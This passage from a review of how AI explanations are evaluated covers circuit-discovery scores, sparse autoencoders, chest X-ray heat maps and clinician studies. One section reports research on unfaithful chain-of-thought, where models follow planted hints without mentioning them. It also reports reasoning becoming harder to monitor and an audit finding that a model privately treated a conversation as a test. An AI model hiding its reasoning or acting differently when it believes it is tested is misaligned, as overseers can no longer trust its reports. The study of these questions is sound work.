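They then compared circuits found by four automatic methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal would change the output too much. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, and EAP-IG improves the estimate with Integrated Gradients. Edge-SP uses optimisation to learn which connections to keep. The first three columns of numbers give the share of pairs in which the score ranked the worse circuit above the better one on the four language-model tasks, and the last column gives the share on InterpBench.

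| Method | Resampling | Average | Zero | InterpBench, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 7.2% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 2.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 8.4% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 16.2% |

Changing the scoring formula did not solve the problem. With all four methods pooled, the KL score gave the wrong choice in 18.0% of pairs on the language-model tasks under resampling, and two scores based on the margin between right and wrong answers did so in 16.4% and 17.6%.

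Most of the errors under resampling were small. For the four search methods on the language-model tasks, the wrong choice was worse by an average of between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points. Among the hand-edited circuits for the same tasks, the median difference was 1 point, though 333 of the 2,879 errors involved a difference of at least 5 points. Geng and colleagues ran each prompt with signals from three others, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 1 point is three answers out of 300. Some of these errors could be due only to how the prompts were split between sets.

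Others may arise because the score and the check measure different things. Suppose the intact model favours "John" by 52% to 48%. A circuit that reverses those percentages has a divergence of only 0.003 but gets the answer wrong. On another prompt, a circuit that lowers the probability of the right answer from 95% to 70% still gets it right, but its divergence is more than sixty times as large. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this difference and argue that it leads people to choose worse circuits in practice.

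Another weakness is that the check on new prompts itself uses resampling. It measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's answers when the rest of the network carries signals from other prompts. A circuit could do well because those signals don't disrupt it, even if it is a poor account of how the intact model works. The jump to 53.4% therefore shows that zeros and resampling give different results about which circuits are good, but it isn't independent evidence that resampling is right. A check that used zeros would probably have made resampling look unreliable instead.

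Some evidence supports the check. The ten known InterpBench circuits matched their models' answers at least 97% of the time, and the match generally fell as the researchers replaced more of a circuit. For indirect objects, the match fell from 99% with the published circuit to 48% after they replaced three quarters of it. But the published circuit for Python documentation matched only 34% of the answers, and three of the four search methods found circuits that did slightly better on average. Geng and colleagues say that matching answers does not prove that a circuit is the actual mechanism.

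They attribute the wrong choices to what they call context distortion, meaning that the replaced signals change the conditions in which the circuit operates. To test this, they selected 100 errors that had occurred on both sets of prompts and had lost at least half a point. For each pair of circuits, they restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits and scored both again. In 96 of the 100 pairs, the score then ranked the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections that the search could choose from, typically a single group, was enough.

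A success rate of 96 out of 100 is less impressive than it sounds because the search could try up to 50 random selections per pair and needed only one to succeed. Knowing how often the same search overturns a correct choice would help. The restored signals may also supply information that the circuit could not compute alone. Even so, a preference that depends on a few signals outside both circuits is a weak basis for choosing between them. Researchers comparing two circuits should at least check that the same one wins under several replacements.

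### MIB: fixing the choices for everyone

If each paper chooses its own replacement and formula, nobody can compare the results. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), therefore fixes both. It covers indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school-level science questions, on four language models with between 117 million and 8 billion parameters. Each prompt has a partner prompt that supplies the replacement signals. The organisers keep some of the test prompts private so that nobody can tune a method to them.

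The basic measure, *m*, is how strongly the output favours the right answer to the original prompt over the right answer to its partner. For a circuit *C* and the full network *N*,

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where ∅ is the network with everything replaced. An empty circuit gets 0, and a circuit that favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the full network gets 1. To avoid depending on one circuit size, MIB computes *f* for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and summarises the curve in two ways:

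$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk\qquad\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1\bigl|1-f(C_k)\bigr|\,dk$$

Here *k* is the proportion of connections kept. A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best possible circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0.

Mueller and colleagues introduced two scores because researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two goals. A language model contains components that work against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can favour that answer more strongly than the model does. If *f* were 1.3 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.3 and CMD would be 0.3. An exact copy of the model would get a CPR of 1, which is worse, and a CMD of 0, which is better. One version of EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 on the task of identifying indirect objects in Gemma-2. CPR is useful for finding the components that help with a task, but only CMD measures fidelity.

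EAP-IG did best on average. These are some of the results for indirect objects:

| Method | Distance (CMD), GPT-2 | Distance (CMD), Qwen-2.5 | Recovery of a known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, input version | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activation version | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| EAP, partner prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP, averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Exact effect of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
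| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

For the last column, Mueller and colleagues trained a model in the style of InterpBench to carry out the task with a circuit they had specified. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a connection from that circuit above one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5.

The methods rank differently in each column. EAP with averages has a large distance on both language models but is second best at recovering the known circuit. Measuring the exact effect of each connection gives the smallest distance on GPT-2 but recovers the known circuit worse than guessing does. The small trained model may not resemble GPT-2, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that the exact method did poorly because it was slow, which led them to run it on fewer examples. Still, a small distance does not seem to guarantee that a method has found the right connections.

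EAP also had a smaller distance when it searched with partner prompts than with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since MIB also uses partner prompts for scoring. A shared benchmark has everyone score circuits the same way, which is a real gain, but it still favors methods that search with the kind of prompt used for scoring, as the deletion test favored RISE. Geng and colleagues scored single circuits rather than MIB's curves, but their findings are relevant here because MIB also puts signals from another prompt around a circuit.

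MIB's other track tests claims about where a model stores a particular quantity. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain features inside a model record whether to carry the one in an addition. The tester gives the model "17 + 25", which requires a carry, and overwrites those features with their values from "30 + 47", which doesn't. If the researcher is right, the output should change from 42 to 32. The score is how often the model's output matches such predictions.

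Distributed alignment search, which uses the predictions to learn features, did best overall. On the carrying task with Llama-3.1, its features scored 54% on average across layers, against 47% for the plain numbers in the model's internal vectors and 38% for features from sparse autoencoders. Part of that lead comes from training the features to maximise this same score. The comparison between plain numbers and autoencoder features is fairer, because the researchers selected both in the same way. Across the tasks, the autoencoder features did no better than the plain numbers.

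*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that used MIB, held at a workshop on language-model interpretability. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the importance scores from several existing methods and got the best CPR results. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, which gave very small distances on most tasks. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, however, its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for ordinary EAP-IG. A third method was among the best for indirect objects on GPT-2, with a distance of 0.02, but had a distance of 0.57 on Qwen-2.5, and a single average over tasks and models would hide such failures.

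In the other track, one team improved on the earlier results by extracting features with more flexible, non-linear transformations. The resulting score is harder to interpret, because a flexible enough transformation might compute the quantity itself instead of finding it in the model.

### Sparse autoencoders and whether their features recur

The units of a language model are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of more meaningful features. If *h* is the list of numbers at one point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

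$$\hat h=b+\sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

where *b* is a constant, *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *z*ᵢ is how active the feature is. Training makes the approximation close to *h* while keeping most of the *z*ᵢ at zero. There are usually far more features than numbers in *h*, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single idea, such as French text or a legal contract.

An obvious metric is how well the model works when *ĥ* replaces *h*. Researchers often report the share of the damage avoided, compared with replacing *h* by zeros. If the model's prediction error is 2.0 when intact, 2.5 with the autoencoder and 10.0 with zeros, the autoencoder recovers 7.5 of 8.0, or 94%. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that such numbers mislead. He estimated that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model as poor as one trained with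 less than a tenth of the computing power, and sometimes less than a hundredth. The estimate relies on an extrapolation that is hard to do well, but replacing *h* by zeros does so much damage that almost any other replacement scores well by comparison.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced *SAEBench* to test whether autoencoders are useful for other purposes. Its eight metrics cover how interpretable the features are, how well they separate different concepts, and practical uses such as removing a piece of knowledge from a model. They applied it to more than 200 autoencoders of eight types. Improvements on the usual technical metrics did not reliably improve practical performance. Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small sets of features inside larger ones, scored slightly worse on the usual metrics but were much better at separating concepts.

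Mueller and colleagues object that benchmarks like SAEBench compare methods only within one class. SAEBench can identify the best autoencoder, but a ranking of autoencoders can't show whether plain units would do as well. MIB found that they did on its tasks, but it tested only two public collections of autoencoders, so the result may not hold for others.

More recent work also suggests that researchers gave up on plain units too early. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected individual neurons without extra training and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons were in the model's processing layers, whereas MIB's plain numbers came mostly from the stream of information passing between layers, so the two results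 support each other only loosely.

If the features are real parts of the model, training a second autoencoder on the same data should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights and matching features with similar directions. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features each and were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features recurred. An older type of autoencoder was more stable than the one that was then standard. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list instability across repeated training as a failure mode of sparse autoencoders.

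The language model was identical in both runs, so the differences come from the explanation method alone. This makes them easier to judge than the changes in SHAP values after a lender retrains its model. A feature that appears in only one run may still be real. If the model contains far more meaningful directions than the autoencoder has room for, two runs can pick different ones. But the result does mean that one autoencoder's features cannot be treated as the complete and only list.

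A later paper by Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), which argues that researchers should make such consistency a priority, reports a similarity of 0.80 between runs for well-chosen autoencoders. This is an average similarity, while the earlier 30% is a share of features, so the two are not directly comparable. Interpreting either number also requires knowing the rule for matching features. For example, if half of the features had a match with a similarity of 0.99 and the other half had one of 0.61, the average would be 0.80, but only half of the features would recur under a cutoff of 0.7.

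### Explanations in words

Someone still has to say what each feature or neuron means. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated this with GPT-4. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation, such as "words about money". It then used only that explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of other passages. The explanation's score reflects how well the predictions matched the neuron's real activity. Of the roughly 300,000 neurons in the language model studied, just over 1,000 had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

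The choice of test passages affects this score. Suppose a neuron is active on "bank", "loan" and "river" but not on "tree" or "song". The explanation "words about money" correctly predicts the neuron's activity on every word except "river", and the correlation between predicted and actual activity is 0.67. If "river" is left out of the test, the correlation is 1. A tester who looks only at passages where the neuron is most active can easily miss its other uses.

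Explanations of a model's behaviour can also be scored by how well they help people predict it, as Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly, with the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader would expect the same model to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, the explanation was misleading, however sensible it sounded. They found that models' explanations often led to wrong predictions, and that the explanations people found plausible did not lead to more accurate ones, so alignment again did not indicate fidelity.

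Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the reader an explanation by default. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model's answer changes to C, the hint presumably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and the test may be harsh, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down but may need written steps for a long calculation. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, believe that their team at Google DeepMind has moved the field away from the view that "chain of thought is often unfaithful".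 However, models seem to need written steps less than they used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

This has increased interest in tools that translate a model's internal activity directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the better the description scores. This method also scores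 explanations by prediction, but the network that makes the prediction was trained alongside the one that writes the description.

Training could therefore produce wording that the second copy decodes perfectly but a person misunderstands. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being interpretable or faithful. They still found that the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models, and could reveal, for instance, a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a conversation as a test, although its output never mentioned this. They backed up these cases with other methods. This corroboration matters more than a good reconstruction score because it tests the meaning a person would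 take from the descriptions.

In December 2026, Lindsey, of Anthropic, wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, and that the company's interpretability team had turned to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text was proving easier. Anthropic was already building monitors on tools that do this and running them in production, but the team did not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

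## Alignment: comparing heat maps with radiologists on chest X-rays

Alignment measures how closely a model's heat map matches the diseased area a radiologist has outlined on a chest X-ray. The scores are easy to understand, but the outline only shows where the disease is, and the model may have based its answer on something else in the image.

### Overlap, brightest points and marked words

The usual overlap score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the Jaccard index applied to areas:

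$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap G|}{|H\cup G|}$$

Here *H* is the set of pixels that the heat map highlights and *G* is the set inside the expert's outline. Suppose the outline contains 400 pixels, the heat map highlights 600, and 200 pixels are in both. The two areas together cover 800 pixels, so the IoU is 200/800, or 0.25.

A heat map has a value at every pixel, so the tester must choose a cut-off above which a pixel counts as highlighted. If a higher cut-off leaves 300 highlighted pixels, 180 of them inside the outline, the IoU rises to 180/520, or 0.35, even though the heat map is the same.

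The hit rate needs no cut-off. The tester takes the brightest point of each heat map and counts a hit if it lies inside the outline. This measure is more lenient than the IoU about shape and size, and it can give the opposite result. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) shows a heat map for fluid around the lungs that has an IoU of only 0.078 but still scores a hit. In another example, a radiologist's outline has an IoU of 0.682, but when asked for the single most representative point, the radiologist chose one outside the reference area.

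For text, words that people have marked as evidence take the place of the outline. ERASER, the benchmark that introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency, includes these human rationales for all seven of its data sets. DeYoung and colleagues count a model's passage as a match if its IoU with a marked passage, measured in words, is above 0.5. Suppose a person marks six words and the model selects four, three of which are the same. The IoU is 3/7, or 0.43, so the passage doesn't match. Counting single words gives partial credit. Of the model's words, 75% are correct, and they cover 50% of the marked words, which gives an F1 score of 0.6.

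People don't fully agree with one another either. On the six data sets where DeYoung and colleagues measured human agreement, the average F1 score ranged from 0.62 to 0.87. The instructions to annotators also affect what counts as correct. In one data set, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. When the answer was "neither", annotators could mark words only in the second sentence, so an explanation that includes a word from the first sentence loses points no matter how much the model relied on that word.

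### Radiologists against seven heat-map methods

Saporta and colleagues used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, with a test set of 668 images from 500 patients. They looked at ten findings, including an enlarged heart, lung lesions, and support devices such as tubes. They trained three types of convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, and combined 30 trained networks for each test. They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on all three types, and four more methods on only one, DenseNet121.

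Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others independently outlined the same findings, and the researchers scored these outlines against the reference in the same way as the heat maps. The scores gave a human benchmark by showing how closely one group of radiologists agrees with another. For each finding, the comparison used only images where the network had detected it, so that heat maps were not penalised for missed diagnoses.

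Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best but was clearly worse than the radiologists. In the July 2022 version of the paper, its IoU was on average 26.6% below the human benchmark and its hit rate 29.4% below. The IoU difference varied widely by finding. Grad-CAM scored 76.2% lower than the benchmark for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). It also beat the radiologists' IoU on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but its hit rate was not significantly better than theirs on any finding.

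The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. Part of this is probably due to Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which has only ten by ten cells when DenseNet121 processes a 320-pixel image. If a lesion fills a quarter of one cell and the heat map highlights exactly that cell, the IoU is 0.25, even though no other choice of cells would score higher.

Support devices are the most puzzling case. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, the network would score the one with the device higher about 97% of the time. Yet the heat map's IoU was only 0.163, and its brightest point was on the device in 36% of cases. The network may have relied on something other than the device, or it may have relied on the device while Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong area. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

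### A mask that ignores the X-ray

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, had already combined a localisation test with three others. They applied eight methods to networks trained on 10,675 X-rays for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and 14,863 for pneumonia. Their localisation score, the area under the precision–recall curve, rewards a heat map for giving higher values to pixels inside the expert's outline or box than to those outside. These are some of the results:

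| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best heat-map method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the experts' earlier marks | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The third row is a single fixed mask, the average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation data. It uses neither the patient's X-ray nor the network, but it beat seven of the eight methods on pneumonia because pneumonia tends to appear in similar parts of the image. A heat-map method could therefore get a respectable score just by marking the lungs.

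XRAI, which highlights whole regions instead of single pixels, located both diseases best but failed the weight-randomisation test on both data sets. After all the weights were randomised, XRAI's heat maps still resembled the originals more than its heat maps for two different X-rays usually resemble each other. Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM passed this version of the test. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM had failed in the original experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, so whether a method passes depends partly on the data and the pass mark.

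The remaining two tests compared heat maps from two separately trained networks of the same type (repeatability) and of different types (reproducibility). XRAI did best on both, with a structural similarity on pneumonia of 0.836 between networks of the same type and 0.754 between types. But a method that follows the outlines in the image more than the network would also do well here, because its maps change little when the network changes. It would fail the randomisation test for the same reason. All eight methods failed at least one of the four tests, and Arun and colleagues advised anyone who wants to locate a disease to train a network for that purpose.

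### Plausible and faithful explanations

Suppose one hospital places a metal marker in the corner of its X-rays, and most of its patients have pneumonia. A network trained on these images may learn to detect the marker. A faithful heat map would then highlight the marker, so it would get an IoU of 0 and count as a miss. A method that always outlines the lungs would score better and hide the problem.

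Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, their terms for alignment and fidelity. In their view, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and wrongly believes that the accompanying explanation describes the model's reasoning.

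They argue that human judgement should not be used to measure fidelity. If people understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation, they wouldn't need one. They also object to reference answers written by people, because these record what the model ought to use, and an explanation should also work for a model that gets things wrong.

Alignment scores can still be useful if other tests have shown that a method is faithful to a particular network. In that case, a heat map that highlights the marker is evidence of a fault in the network. Without such tests, a low score may come from a fault in either the network or the method, and a high score may mean only that the method highlights places where disease is common.

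Researchers still confuse fidelity to the model with agreement with human reasoning. *Saliency-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark for heat maps, describes good methods as highlighting the regions that influence a model's prediction and so "aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning". No heat map could do both for the marker-detecting network. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) reports a variant of the insertion test on chest X-rays. A version of Integrated Gradients scored 0.735 and a random mask 0.683, but XRAI (0.610) and Grad-CAM (0.594) scored lower than the random mask. Because XRAI and Grad-CAM had produced more focused heat maps, the paper recommends caution about the metric. Caution is reasonable given the problems with removal tests, but a focused heat map is not evidence that the metric is wrong.

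Heat maps can also be compared with where radiologists look. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists and found that, on one metric, Grad-CAM matched their gaze about as well as they matched one another. With gaze data, radiologists don't need to draw outlines, but they also look at areas to rule out disease. Because gaze is a record of human attention, this comparison also measures alignment.

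### Can a heat map reveal a wrong diagnosis?

The studies by Saporta, Arun and their colleagues are now several years old, but heat maps have not done much better in newer tests. In 2025, *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* reported a blinded check of 150 Grad-CAM maps for three-dimensional scans. The maps came from an older network design that the paper compared with its own. A radiologist judged that 37 of them highlighted the right slice of the scan and that none pointed accurately to the core of the lesion.

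A hospital might accept imprecise heat maps if they at least warned doctors when a prediction was wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested this in November 2026 in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on other NIH patients, CheXpert images from Stanford, and images from two hospitals in Hanoi. The test covered 25,554 X-rays with up to twelve findings in each, or 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital, so there were many errors for the heat maps to flag.

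Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for the transformer on 520 Stanford findings that radiologists had also located. The radiologists' hit rate was 0.888. Results varied widely between diseases. DenseNet-121's heat maps had a hit rate of 0.964 for enlarged hearts in the NIH data but only 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining in the Hanoi data.

When a hospital uses such a network, it has no expert outline to compare with the heat map. Chapagai and colleagues therefore used a cruder measure of plausibility, which needs only the position of the chest:

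$$E=\frac{\text{share of the heat map's total value inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest occupies}}$$

If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 96% of the heat map's total value, *E* is 1.6. A heat map spread evenly over the image has an *E* of 1. For DenseNet-121, the median *E* was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites, for both correct findings and false alarms.

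The researchers then calculated how often a correct finding would have a higher *E* than a false alarm, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They did the same for the network's confidence, measured as the distance of its score from the cut-off for reporting a finding. These are the results for DenseNet-121:

| Site | Heat map (*E*) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
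| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence modestly helped to identify errors at every site, while the heat map helped only in Hanoi. Adding *E* to a confidence-based error detector tuned at the NIH made it worse in Hanoi. After accounting for confidence, heat maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to accompany false alarms at the NIH, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error, whereas in Hanoi it was a sign that the prediction was correct. The researchers attribute much of this reversal to the different mix of diseases at each site.

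In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's reported findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half the model was most confident about reduced the rate to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest *E* reduced it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by *E* slightly increased the rate.

The design of DenseNet-121 helps to explain why its heat maps added so little. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, the heat map *M* satisfies

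$$\sum_{u,v}M(u,v)=HW\,(z-b)$$

where *HW* is the number of cells in the grid, *z* is the network's score for the disease and *b* is a constant. The heat map is therefore the score itself, spread over the image. A confident false alarm has a high score, so its heat map must contain strong evidence somewhere, and in this study that evidence was usually in the chest, just as it was for correct findings.

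*E* is a coarse measure, since a heat map can be entirely inside the chest and still miss the lesion. Software extracted the NIH diagnoses from written reports, so some of the "false alarms" in that dataset were probably correct diagnoses. But the Stanford and Hanoi diagnoses came from panels of radiologists. The transformer also gave much the same result with LIME and SHAP as with Grad-CAM, and both networks passed the weight-randomisation test. So a heat map can depend on what the network learned and look medically sensible without indicating whether the diagnosis is correct.

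### What user studies measure

Researchers can also ask doctors to judge explanations directly. Many user studies record stated trust or satisfaction, which is easy to collect but is weak evidence of fidelity. Arun and colleagues mention eye specialists who rated Guided Backprop highly despite its problems in technical tests. But surgeons gave heat maps the lowest average satisfaction score of the techniques they saw in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, an October 2026 study of software that recognises anatomy during surgery. One objected that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident".

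Studies that ask people to predict the model's output come closer to testing fidelity, because the predictions are checked against what the model actually does. People may guess the output from general knowledge, so a careful study also needs a group that makes predictions without the explanation.

For a hospital, the most relevant outcome is the quality of doctors' decisions. The heat map's effect on those decisions is easiest to isolate if doctors see the scan and the model's prediction before they see the heat map. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) used this design with three radiologists and 160 X-rays. It also included ten random heat maps and ten made from expert outlines. If the random heat maps help as much as the model's, the benefit probably comes from looking at the scan a second time.

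In a similar experiment, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's predictions and 88.5% when they also had heat maps. The 0.8-percentage-point gain from heat maps, about seven of 875 readings, was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found a low risk of bias in only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%), including this one.

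Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a larger randomised study that shows what can happen when the model is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, they asked doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. According to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. With an ordinary model and its explanations, accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than when the clinicians worked unaided, a gain that combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation.

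Some of the models were deliberately biased, and these seriously reduced the clinicians' accuracy. Their explanations had poor alignment because they showed the bias. In one case they highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. But the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that seeing the explanations did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

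A good result would not prove fidelity either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions. The system would be useful, although none of its explanations would describe how the model works.

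### XAI-Arena: a language model as the judge

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) tried replacing human raters with a language model. In four roles (developer, data scientist, manager and end user), GPT-5.4 rated explanations on a seven-point scale for eight qualities, including clarity, actionability (whether the explanation helps someone decide what to do) and faithfulness. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME and three other methods, applied to four types of model for tabular data. The project collected 138,016 ratings.

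To check GPT-5.4's ratings, the researchers asked 48 people to rate explanations of predictions about whether a telephone customer would leave. The rank correlation between the average human ratings and GPT-5.4's was 0.693. This figure is based on only 32 pairs of numbers, from eight qualities and four explanations, and may partly reflect differences between the qualities. If people and GPT-5.4 both rate every explanation high for clarity and low for transparency, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about which explanation is best.

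The correlations for single qualities show how uncertain the result is. For faithfulness the correlation was 0.8, but with four explanations and no ties, one in six random rankings would do at least as well. For actionability it was −0.894, so GPT-5.4 ranked the explanations in almost the opposite order to people. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues treat these correlations as exploratory and do not propose to replace human studies.

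Even perfect agreement with people would not show that GPT-5.4 can judge fidelity, since the human raters couldn't see how the explained model worked either. GPT-5.4 received a description of the task, the type of model, the name of the explanation method and the explanation. For explanations of single predictions, it also received the prediction and some of the input values. It could not run the model on a changed input, so it would have had little chance of detecting a swap between the SHAP values of two equally believable features.

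Its faithfulness ratings seem to depend heavily on a method's reputation. The choice of explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in them, and SHAP got the highest average. For SHAP and LIME, the researchers compared the ratings with a removal test. The correlation was −0.127, so explanations that did better on the test got, if anything, slightly lower ratings. Removal tests have their own faults, so this result alone doesn't prove the ratings wrong. The ratings did correlate with stability, at up to 0.749, but the researchers suggest this may be partly because SHAP is both more stable than LIME and rated as more faithful.

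A more capable language model would have the same problem given the same information. Querying the model being explained could help, but the language model would then be running a fidelity test, and its rating of the explanation would add little.

### The dispute over explanations in medicine

Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning for health care, and her co-authors argue that current methods of explaining AI models fail in too many ways to support decisions about individual patients. For such decisions, they call it a false hope that explainable AI will make models more transparent, help doctors to trust them and reduce bias. For instance, a heat map that highlights the lower left lung doesn't show whether the model responded to a patch of pneumonia, the edge of a rib or the brightness of the image. A doctor who expects pneumonia there may take the heat map as confirmation.

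In a talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept that concerns about the reliability of explanation methods are valid but defend explainable AI more broadly. They argue that explanations remain central to how people work with these systems and help prevent a loss of human control, which rigorous clinical validation alone cannot prevent. A validated model may still be used on a patient unlike any in the trial, and a doctor who sees only the model's score has no reasoning to examine or challenge.

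The evidence so far supports Ghassemi's position on individual patients. Chapagai and colleagues found that the network's confidence detected errors better than its heat maps did, and clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study did not benefit even when the explanation showed the model's mistake. Cinà and colleagues describe a real need, but an explanation can meet it only if it is faithful and the doctor knows how to use it.

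Heat maps are more promising for audits, because an auditor can look for patterns across many images and test them. If heat maps from one hospital repeatedly highlight a metal marker, the auditor can cover the marker and run the network again. A large change in the scores would suggest that the network relies on the marker, though the auditor should also cover a patch of the same size elsewhere, in case covering any part of the image changes the scores. The test is still worth doing if the heat maps all highlight the lungs, since a heat-map method that favours the lungs would miss the marker.

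## Credit denials: commercial explanation tools tested on the same models

A US lender that refuses a loan must by law give its reasons in an adverse action notice, and those reasons must be accurate. If a machine-learning model made the decision, the lender usually needs an explanation method to find the reasons, and several companies sell software for this. It therefore matters which of these tools have good fidelity and how to test for it.

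### What a denial notice must contain

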